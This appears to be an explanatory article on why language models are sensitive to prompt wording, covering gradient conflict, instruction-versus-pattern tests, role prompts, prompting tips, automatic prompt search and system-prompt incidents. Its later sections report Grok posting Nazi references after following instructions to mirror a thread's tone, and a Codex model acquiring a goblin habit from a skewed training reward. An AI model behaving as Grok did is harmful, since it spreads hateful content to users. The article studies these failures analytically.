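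That sounds worse than it is. Suppose that a model has two parameters, and that one phrasing gives the gradient (3, 1) and another (3, −1). They conflict on half of the parameters, yet their average, (3, 0), is almost as long as either of them. Sadrieh therefore also measured how much of the gradients' length is lost in averaging:

cancellation = 1 − (length of the average gradient) / (average length of the gradients).

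In the example this is 5%. In the Llama model it was 19.7%, or about a fifth. The average cosine similarity between two templates' gradients was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and even the most opposed pair reached 0.29. The phrasings mostly push the model the same way and disagree over details. Chance would produce far more conflict. With five templates, roughly the average number per dataset in the training set, random pushes would disagree on

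1 − 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 94%

of the parameters.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had similar results, with conflict on 63% of the parameters and a loss of 17.5%. The conflict was greatest in the first layers and declined with depth, by 23 percentage points between the first layer and the last. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chu's account, in which phrasings drift further apart, but gradients and hidden states are different, so both observations could be right.

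Some evidence suggests that the conflict contributes to brittleness. When Sadrieh removed it during tuning, the variation between wordings fell by nearly half in the two smallest models. This benefit disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters, where the conflict was just as strong but Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. The causal claim therefore has support in models of about a billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it holds for the large models people use.

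### No wording is best for every question

If some phrasings were simply better than others, developers could find the best one and keep it. Sadrieh tested this by comparing two ranges. The global span is the average score of the best template minus that of the worst. For the local span, one takes the best score minus the worst score separately for each question, and then averages over the questions. The interaction between template and question is

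ρ = 1 − global span / local span.

If one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question, the two spans are equal and ρ is 0. In the earlier table, accuracy was 50% under all four wordings, so the global span is 0. The local span, averaged over the four items, is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, so ρ is 1.

Across four models and 11 datasets not used in tuning them, ρ averaged 54%. The thesis describes this as the interaction's share of the variability within examples, but ρ compares ranges, whereas the brittleness score is a share of variance. ρ varied widely between datasets. It averaged only 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on almost every example. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it reached 93% in the smallest model. ρ was also lower in larger models, falling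 from 66% to 41% between the two Qwen models and from 57% to 53% between the two Llama models.

Guessing can raise ρ, because a new wording can change many guesses while barely changing the average. This may explain some of the interaction, and would also explain why the interaction shrinks as models improve. Either way, the template with the best average will still fail on some questions that another template would have gotten right. The best template to train on also differed from model to model.

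### Instructions compete with patterns

Later training makes instructions count for more, but the pretrained tendency to continue a pattern remains. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested what models do when the two conflict. Each conversation opened with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", and asked one more question to see whether the model would follow the instruction ("USA") or the pattern ("EU").

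Five of the instructions called for a fixed phrase like this one. Another eight called for varied responses, such as translating into Russian when the inserted turns were in French, or writing JavaScript when they used Python. The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and the number of contradicting turns after which that rate first fell to 50% or below.

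| Model | Fixed phrase: followed (%) | Turns until 50% | Varied response: followed (%) | Turns until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| Average of all 13 | 27 | 7 | 43 | 12 |

For four of the models, a single contradicting answer lowered the rate for fixed phrases to 50% or less. Capability doesn't explain the differences, since GPQA scores had no significant correlation with resistance to the pattern. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for Llama's results. They also tested OLMo 3.1 after each stage of training and found that preference training brought the largest gain.

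The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the instructed phrase 87% of the time when the phrase was true or friendly, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", but only 6% of the time when it was told to say the opposite. A test with agreeable instructions can therefore overstate how well a model follows other instructions.

Models kept to the instruction better when it called for varied responses than when it called for fixed phrases. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further tasks. When the models had to classify each question as science or humanities, which requires reading the question but produces a one-word answer, they switched to the pattern about as easily as with fixed phrases. When they had to write a few sentences of facts on an unrelated topic, they kept to the instruction at least as well as in the original varied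 tasks. Varied output therefore seems to help models follow the instruction more than attention to the question does. Camassa and Shiller suggest that repeated short answers trigger parts of the network that copy earlier text, but this is conjecture, since their experiments measured only outputs.

Both models compared did much better when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.2 with a medium reasoning budget followed fixed-phrase instructions 64% of the time, compared with 17% without reasoning (the main results give 10% for the same model). For varied responses, its rate rose from 57% to 92%. Hermes 4, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 2% to 68% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% for varied responses. But in some cases Hermes worked through the conflict correctly in its reasoning and still gave the answer that fit the pattern.

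So a model can arrive at the right response and still not produce it. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in models' hidden states. On five yes-or-no judgement tasks, they measured how much task information these states contained at the tokens of the item being judged and at the output tokens. When the prompt changed, the information at the item's tokens stayed largely stable and correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour, while the information at the output tokens varied. This matches Maiti and Chowdhury's result for Qwen2.5, which usually chose the same topic under two prompts but rarely produced valid JSON under one of them.

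Camassa and Shiller's experiment establishes that an instruction is one influence among several on the next token, and that surrounding text can outweigh it. But they never reworded their instructions, so they did not directly measure prompt sensitivity, and they acknowledge that their setting is artificial. It also isn't clear that following the pattern is always a mistake, because a user who has received "EU" fifty times without objecting may seem to have accepted it. Still, the influence of surrounding text may partly explain why worked examples, separators and added sentences matter. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes experiments in which just one sentence separated an instruction redefining a word from the model's use of that word. The model's behaviour depended on how that sentence related to the instruction.

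The competing pattern can come from training as well as from the prompt. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models with instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a familiar task, and reports failures on three tasks. Similarly, when Ismailov and Asanova edited well-known programming problems, models sometimes solved the original problem instead.

### Role prompts and the assistant character

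A prompt that begins "You are an experienced editor" gives the model a role as well as a task. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) investigates how firmly models keep to that default.

They collected 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then answered 240 questions in every role. For each role, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the responses that expressed it well enough, and they did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

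axis = average hidden state as the default assistant − average over the roles.

The assistant axis lay close to the direction along which the roles differed most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the axis away from the assistant, the models became more willing to fully take on other identities, and a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. This is good evidence that the axis influences which character a model plays. The same directions appear in Gemma's base model, so they probably come from pretraining.

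It is conjecture that a role prompt lowers task success by moving the model away from its trained character. The experiments concern identity and harmful or bizarre behaviour, and don't show that ordinary tasks suffer. The axis also gives reason to doubt that most role prompts matter much. "Summarizer" was among the roles most similar to Gemma's default assistant, so telling a model that it is an editor before asking for our 50-word summary would presumably move it very little. Telling it that it is a pirate, one of the roles least similar to Qwen's assistant, might move it further.

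Drift from the model's default character is also unlikely to explain the effects of typos and separators. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed in their default character during well-defined tasks, how-to questions and coding. They drifted mainly when users confided emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings.

### Does familiar wording work better?

A common idea is that models do best with the kind of wording they met most often in training. One way to measure familiarity is perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to the model. For a prompt of n tokens,

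perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ).

If a model gave every token of a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity would be 20. Ordinary phrasing has low perplexity, and misspelt words raise it.

Several results fit the idea. For example, Sun and colleagues found that performance dropped more when instructions were further from those used in tuning, and typos hurt every model in Brittlebench.

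Other results don't fit the familiarity explanation. In Su and colleagues' test of separators, an exclamation mark or an @ sign did best in four of the five models, ahead of the conventional line break. When Dong and colleagues changed word limits in steps of ten, success rose and fell between neighbouring lengths that must be about equally familiar. The interaction Sadrieh found between template and question doesn't fit either. A template is roughly as familiar with one question in its slot as with another, so familiarity alone should produce nearly the same ranking of templates for every question. The rankings were nearly the same on HellaSwag but not on most of the other datasets. Familiarity may therefore help to explain why some phrasings do worse on average, but it is a poor guide to whether a given prompt will fail.

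The modest success of Dong and colleagues' classifier suggests that hidden states may be a better guide. Such a classifier, called a probe, can warn of failure but doesn't identify the cause, since it may respond to something that merely accompanies failure, such as the difficulty of the request.

Models are not reliable judges of their own behaviour either. In the fixed-phrase conversations, Camassa and Shiller asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right in about three quarters of cases. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction also added text to the prompt, which changed some models' results considerably. After making a prediction, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 23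 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 27 points less often.

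## Does common prompting advice work?

Many people rely on prompting tips because neither a prompt's familiarity nor the model's own prediction reliably shows which wording will succeed. Common tips are to say please, be rude, threaten the model, give it an expert role, or tell it to think step by step. Each tip implies that a phrase that helped with some questions will also help with others, and usually that it will help with other models too. Most of these tips do poorly when researchers try them on more questions. Advice to add missing information holds up better.

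### Politeness and rudeness

In the best-known recent study of tone, rude prompts produced more accurate answers than polite ones. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, used ChatGPT to generate 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then wrote each in five tones. Very polite versions opened with phrases like "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and very rude ones with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral versions had no opening phrase. GPT-4o answered every version ten times and was told to reply with only a letter. Its average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

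Four points are two questions in 50. The standard error of a single score, which measures how much it would vary with a different choice of 50 questions, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5 points. The difference between two tones is more precise than that, because both use the same questions. Suppose that rudeness turned exactly two wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else. The standard error of the difference would then be

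√((0.04 − 0.04²) / 50) ≈ 0.028,

and the 95% interval would run from roughly −1 to 9 points, which includes zero.

Dobariya and Kumar still found highly significant differences, because their tests compared the ten runs and GPT-4o's scores barely changed from run to run. Such a test can show that a gap would reappear if GPT-4o answered the same 50 questions again, but not that it holds for other questions. ChatGPT also supplied the answer key, so a couple of errors in it could affect the scores as much as the tone.

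In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the 50-question test for a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026). GPT-4o's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Test | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The gap between the extremes shrank from 4 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first test but significantly better in the second. Variation between runs can't easily explain two significant results in opposite directions, so something else probably changed, such as the version of GPT-4o or its settings.

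The neutral prompts were the most direct, since they contained only the question, but they scored 2.6 points below the very rude ones. This counts against a suggestion by TechCabal, a technology news site that covered the first result, that rude prompts may work because they are more direct.

In contrast, an earlier study by Yin and colleagues (2024) found that very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, according to Dobariya and Kumar. GPT-4's accuracy, however, ranged from 73.86% to 79.09% across eight levels of politeness without steadily rising or falling, and the rudest and politest prompts differed by less than a percentage point. Yin and colleagues' rudest prompt called the model a scumbag, so part of the disagreement between the studies may come from how rude the prompts were.

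In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They took some of their polite and rude phrases from the 50-question study, but calculated uncertainty across questions instead of runs. Neutral and very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones, but the differences were significant only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama. Most were no longer significant when the researchers pooled the subjects. The larger test therefore gives little reason to expect a benefit from ordinary polite or rude phrasing.

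### How the pass mark changes the verdict

Whether a tip works can also depend on how often the model has to answer a question correctly. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt ended with a line telling the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. The second prompt left out this line, the third began with "Please answer the following question", and the fourth began with "I order you to answer the following question".

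The researchers then applied three pass marks. A question passed if the model answered it correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of questions passed:

| Change | Model | All 100 runs | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format line instead of none | GPT-4o | +8.6 | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| Format line instead of none | GPT-4o mini | +12.1 | +10.1 | −1.5 |
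| "Please" instead of "I order you" | GPT-4o | 0.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| "Please" instead of "I order you" | GPT-4o mini | −1.5 | −0.5 | +6.6 |

The format line clearly helped both models at the strictest pass mark, but had no significant effect on either at the most lenient. Suppose that the line raises a model's success on one question from 97% of runs to 100%. The question passes the majority standard with or without the line. But at 97%, and with independent runs, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is only

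0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A strict pass mark therefore magnifies both small improvements in consistency and scoring errors. If the scoring software failed to read one in 100 of the replies given without the format line, the question would fail even if every answer was right.

Of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order you", only the one for GPT-4o mini at the majority standard was significant. GPT-4o's difference at the same standard was in the opposite direction. Effects on individual questions were much larger: GPT-4o's success differed by 61 points between the two phrases on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Differences that large over 100 runs are unlikely to be chance, even among 198 questions, but they nearly cancel out in the average. This agrees with the interaction Sadrieh found between templates and questions. A user with one question can't know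 in advance which phrase will work better.

Meincke and colleagues also report that at the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they set at 25%. That baseline is high, because it fits a guesser who picks one letter per question and repeats it 100 times. A guesser who chose again on each run would almost never pass.

### Threats, flattery and expert roles

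The larger *Mind Your Tone* study also tested ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the tones. One flattering prompt told the model that it was never wrong, and one threatening prompt told it that a mistake would lead to its destruction. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattery | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
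| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models and raised it by 1.3 points in the fourth. The evidence of harm is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It gave effectively the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared tones question by question, and both flattery and threats did significantly worse than neutral prompts. The same model's results also show why 50 questions are too few. Very rude prompts scored 8 points higher than neutral ones on the 50-question test but nearly 4 points lower on the 570 MMLU questions.

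Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone leads a model into different modes of reasoning, which they acknowledge is speculative. A simpler possibility is that some threats led the model to refuse or comment on the threat. Their program looked for a letter in the response, so a reply without one would count as an error. Neither *Mind Your Tone* study tested the related tip of promising the model money.

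Personas and emotional appeals lowered GPT-5's accuracy in Brittlebench, but so did almost every other change, so this is little evidence against these tips in particular. Meincke and colleagues removed a standing instruction that the model was a very intelligent assistant and found no noticeable effect on average accuracy, although the removal may have affected individual questions. This is a weak test of expert roles because the instruction named no expertise. A role can also give the model information about the task, as when "You are an editor at a children's newspaper" indicates who will read a summary. "You are a world-class editor" adds no such information.

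### "Think step by step"

Unlike the other tips, this one asks the model to do something, which is to write out its reasoning before it answers. Doing so can help, but adding "Let's think step by step" doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added the phrase to prompts that asked GPT-4 for a numerical rating. GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it only after the rating. When the researchers explicitly asked for reasons first, GPT-4 complied, but its results were still worse than without the phrase. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall gain from step-by-step prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Alpaca. GPT-3.5 improved on two sets of puzzles, but all three models did worse on another.

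Telling models to show their reasoning step by step produced better results in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), which reused the 570 MMLU questions from the earlier test that had demanded only a letter. With neutral prompts, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and from 81.3% to 87.8% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than a point, perhaps because its default settings had already let it reason in the earlier test. Tone also mattered less for the two models that had been most sensitive to it. The comparison isn't controlled, since the researchers also changed the tone phrases and some settings, but gains this large suggest that "reply with only the letter" substantially lowers accuracy for a model that doesn't otherwise reason before it answers.

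Kumar and Dobariya were mainly interested in the length of the responses, which affects what users pay. GPT-4o wrote an average of 223 tokens for rude prompts and 291 for flattering ones. But the rude prompt included an instruction not to give any extra text, and the flattering prompt did not. That instruction may explain the shorter responses, in which case adding it to a polite prompt might save as much.

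### Which paraphrases help?

If no social cue helps dependably, a particular kind of rewording might. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, ran the largest test of this idea. They took 120 tasks with 200 examples each, and had a specially tuned GPT-3.5 rewrite each task's prompt in 26 ways, such as changing the word forms, the vocabulary or the sentence structure. Five open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters tried every version, including the original:

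120 × 200 × 27 × 5 = 3.24 million combinations.

They scored responses with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

The abstract of Wahle and colleagues' paper gives a median gain of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But for each example, they calculated this median only from the paraphrases that beat the original prompt. Suppose the original scores 0.5 on an example and four paraphrases score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The paraphrases average 0.5, so rewording makes no difference overall. The median of the two better ones is 0.65, which this method counts as a gain of 0.15. To get that gain, a user would have to know beforehand which paraphrases would do better on each example.

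The figures that include losses are more modest, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. Changes in vocabulary brought the largest median gain (1.26%), followed by changes in syntax (1.19%). Changes in word form, such as replacing "should" with "must", did especially well on some kinds of task, but they improved summaries by 23.6% for Command R+, the largest model, and made them about 16% worse for the two smallest. Wahle and colleagues conclude that no type of paraphrase improves accuracy consistently across tasks. Longer prompts were neither better nor worse, and the successful paraphrases were generally no closer to text in a large web corpus than the originals.

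Some of the most successful rewordings added a requirement that the original prompt left out, so they were not really paraphrases. One changed "Determine how people feel about this text" to an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, which specified the permitted answers. Another asked for a "concise headline" instead of a "headline" and raised the score from 0.60 to 0.78.

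### Automatic prompt search

Instead of relying on general tips, a developer can let software look for a good prompt for one task. Most methods repeat a simple cycle: propose a new prompt, score it on example questions, keep it if it does well, and start again. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use a language model to propose the changes:

1. The program divides the examples into one set for learning and another for selection. It starts with a simple prompt and scores it on the selection set.
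2. It picks a prompt to improve. Any prompt with the best score on at least one selection example can qualify, and those that lead on more examples have a higher chance.
3. It runs this prompt on a few learning examples and collects the responses, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
4. A language model reads this material and writes a revised prompt.
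5. If the revision scores higher on the same few examples, the program adds it to the pool and scores it on the selection set. Otherwise it discards it.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Choosing from several prompts in the second step keeps the search from getting stuck. On four benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, whereas a version that always revised the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

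On held-out questions from six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 45.2 to 54.9. GPT-4.1 mini improved by 31 points on HotpotQA, which requires information from several documents, but by only 5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Qwen3 improved by less than 2 points on IFBench. GPT-4.1 mini also gained 10 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, but that is only three of the set's 30 problems.

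In HotpotQA, the starting prompt for one step told the model only to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the query was for a second search, and that it should find documents the first search had missed, not merely rephrase the question. A person given the starting prompt would have had to guess all of this.

Search can also find harmful wording. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, it added trivia to the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils, while keeping the task and the required answer format. GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, so much of the drop may have come from the model failing to report solutions rather than failing to find them.

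### Do optimised prompts carry over to other models?

Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3. The model's average score across six benchmarks rose by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts GEPA found using GPT-4.1 mini itself. Half of this increase came from HotpotQA, and the average gain on the other five benchmarks was 5.3 points.

Other tests of whether optimised prompts transfer between models gave mixed results. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports significant improvements for four models with prompts optimised for others. A prompt from a weaker model, for example, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on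 559 chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. *APO-DD* (2026) found that some prompts that helped a Qwen model left a Gemma model below its starting point. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), exchanging optimised system prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4 points.

These differences may depend partly on what the prompt spells out. An explanation of the task should help any model that lacks it, whereas a correction for one model's habits may not suit another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) offers some support for this. It shortened a worked example as much as possible while keeping it usable by one model, then tested the result on five others. The shortened prompts from two of the models transferred very well, with average scores of 96.7% and 88.8%. A higher temperature produced even shorter prompts, which transferred less well.

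Developers can't assume that an optimised prompt will keep its advantage after an update, because the new version is a different model. GPT-4o's results on the same 50 questions differed between two tests, although it isn't certain that an update caused this.

### Missing information and lucky wording

The advice that works is to state what the model can't otherwise know, such as the purpose of the task, the intended reader, the permitted answers and the format that the next program needs. For our summary, "at most 50 words, for readers who haven't followed the story" makes clear that 50 words is a maximum and who the readers are, which "in 50 words" doesn't. Such a change makes the task itself more definite, so it should also help with other questions and other models, but it isn't a remedy for prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. A useful check is whether the addition would help a capable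 person who had never seen the task, which neither "Would you be so kind" nor a threat would do.

APO-DD's optimised prompts contained detailed rules and examples, but the researchers conclude that adding detail to the task instructions doesn't always improve accuracy. Stating a requirement also doesn't ensure that the model meets it, as the failures with word limits showed.

A lucky wording is one that scores well for no identifiable reason. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes models as "being cajoled, not programmed", because details can matter without any obvious reason. Some lucky wordings have a real effect on one model and task, but many are chosen because chance raised their scores. If a developer tests 20 equally good wordings and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average.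 Retesting the chosen wording on fresh questions removes this advantage, which is why Agrawal and colleagues measured their gains on questions not used in the search.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) separates optimising a prompt for one model, task and dataset from testing a general claim about prompts. A lucky wording can help with the first. A company that sends the same request to the same model a million times can benefit from a two-point gain, provided it tests the prompt on new questions and retests it when the model changes. Someone typing a single question can't run that test, but can still add facts the question leaves out.

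## How reliable are system prompts in deployed products?

A company that runs a chatbot or a coding tool puts the same system prompt in front of every conversation, so one badly chosen line can affect all its users. Outsiders can rarely tell what a single line does, because they don't control the rest of the product. The best-documented cases come from companies that had to explain why a product went wrong.

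### A length limit in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a Claude model works through a task by making tool calls, which are requests to read a file, change it or run a command. Between calls it often writes a few sentences about what it has found and what it will do next. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a lot of this text. When Anthropic brought the model to Claude Code on April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail.

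Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks without seeing any decline. While investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

The models appear to have obeyed the limit, and their obedience is the easiest explanation for the reported side effect on coding. Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for its next token, so a plan written before an edit can improve the edit. Anthropic believes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. The limit on text between tool calls, unlike the one on final responses, had no exception for tasks that needed more detail. A checker like IFEval's would have marked every short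 message as a success even though the programs got worse.

The 3% is Anthropic's own figure and comes from one of several evaluations, and the company doesn't say how much their results vary by chance. This matters because a broad search for harm will turn up some by luck. Suppose that a developer compares two prompts on ten evaluations, that the new line does nothing, and that chance gives each difference a standard deviation of 2 points. A drop of at least 3 points then has a probability of about 6.7% on any one evaluation, and the probability of seeing at least one such drop is

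1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

But both models dropped on the same evaluation. If their errors were independent, chance would produce a shared drop like this on at least one of the ten evaluations only about 4% of the time. The agreement between the models is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop, although their errors are not fully independent because they answered the same questions.

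Anthropic also writes that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can't fully separate the effects of lines that interact. Suppose a model scores 80 with neither of two new lines, 80 with either one alone and 77 with both. Removing either line restores all 3 points, so each would appear responsible for the whole loss, though neither lowers the score on its own. An ablation measures a line's effect in one particular prompt, and the same length limit might be harmless in another product.

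The line explains little of what users had complained about since early March, because it was live for only four days and two other faults lasted longer. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code had the model reason less by default. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic withdrew the line, and treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", don't come from the line as Anthropic published it, and the workaround countered five habits at once.

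Anthropic wrote the limit for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Lines can also go out of date when developers use an old prompt with a new model. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* that, in its guide to that model, Anthropic asks developers to reconsider lines in their chat prompts that tell Claude to think carefully.

### Grok and the tone of the thread

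xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. On July 8, 2025, it posted replies with Nazi references, in some cases without any prompting, and xAI paused its replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI gave two causes without making clear how they are related. One is code. An update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed active for 16 hours, during which outdated code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", in the words of the apology quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. The other is wording. In a passage that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, the company reports that it ran ablations and traced the behaviour to three lines of Grok's instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it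 is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect that in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Presumably the outdated code put these lines into the prompt.

Some press accounts, including in.gr's Greek article on system prompts, *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, mention only the line about political correctness. But xAI singled out the line about tone, saying it made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread instead of declining to join in. In that line, "Reflect that in your response" can mean "take it into account" or "imitate it". An employee replying to a hateful thread on a company's behalf would know which one the company wanted. xAI's statement misquotes the instruction as "follow the tone and context", which leaves only the second meaning.

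Removing lines and checking whether the behaviour stops is a good way to find a cause. However, in its statement, xAI gave no failure rates and didn't say whether any of the three lines was enough by itself. The company also removed the outdated code and rebuilt the surrounding system, so the fact that the behaviour stopped doesn't confirm what role the wording played.

xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the underlying model needs care as well. The company evidently means that it hadn't changed the model that night. Whether an instruction to be blunt and engaging leads to rude jokes or to praise of Hitler still depends on the model that receives it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts". On that description, and on xAI's own, Grok followed some of its instructions at the expense of the values it was supposed to keep, which is closer to the Claude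 Code case than to a model that ignores its system prompt.

Days later, xAI used the system prompt to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company added a line telling the model not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. A comment in the same prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI treated the line as a stopgap.

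### Codex and the goblins

OpenAI also used a line in this way. In April 2026, users found that the instructions for Codex, the company's programming tool, barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The full wording appears in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

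The habit came from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, each with its own system prompt. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore

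(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

Removing the Nerdy prompt wasn't enough to remove the goblins. As mentions rose in training samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI says this happened because some of the model's own goblin-filled responses went back into its training data. A developer who rewards a behaviour only under one system prompt can't count on it appearing only under that prompt.

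OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause, so it added the prohibition to Codex as a mitigation. In.gr writes that the line seems to have solved the problem. OpenAI gives no figures for the line's effect, but it published a command that starts Codex after deleting every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins". Anyone with access to Codex could have used it to count how often the model mentions goblins with and without those lines.

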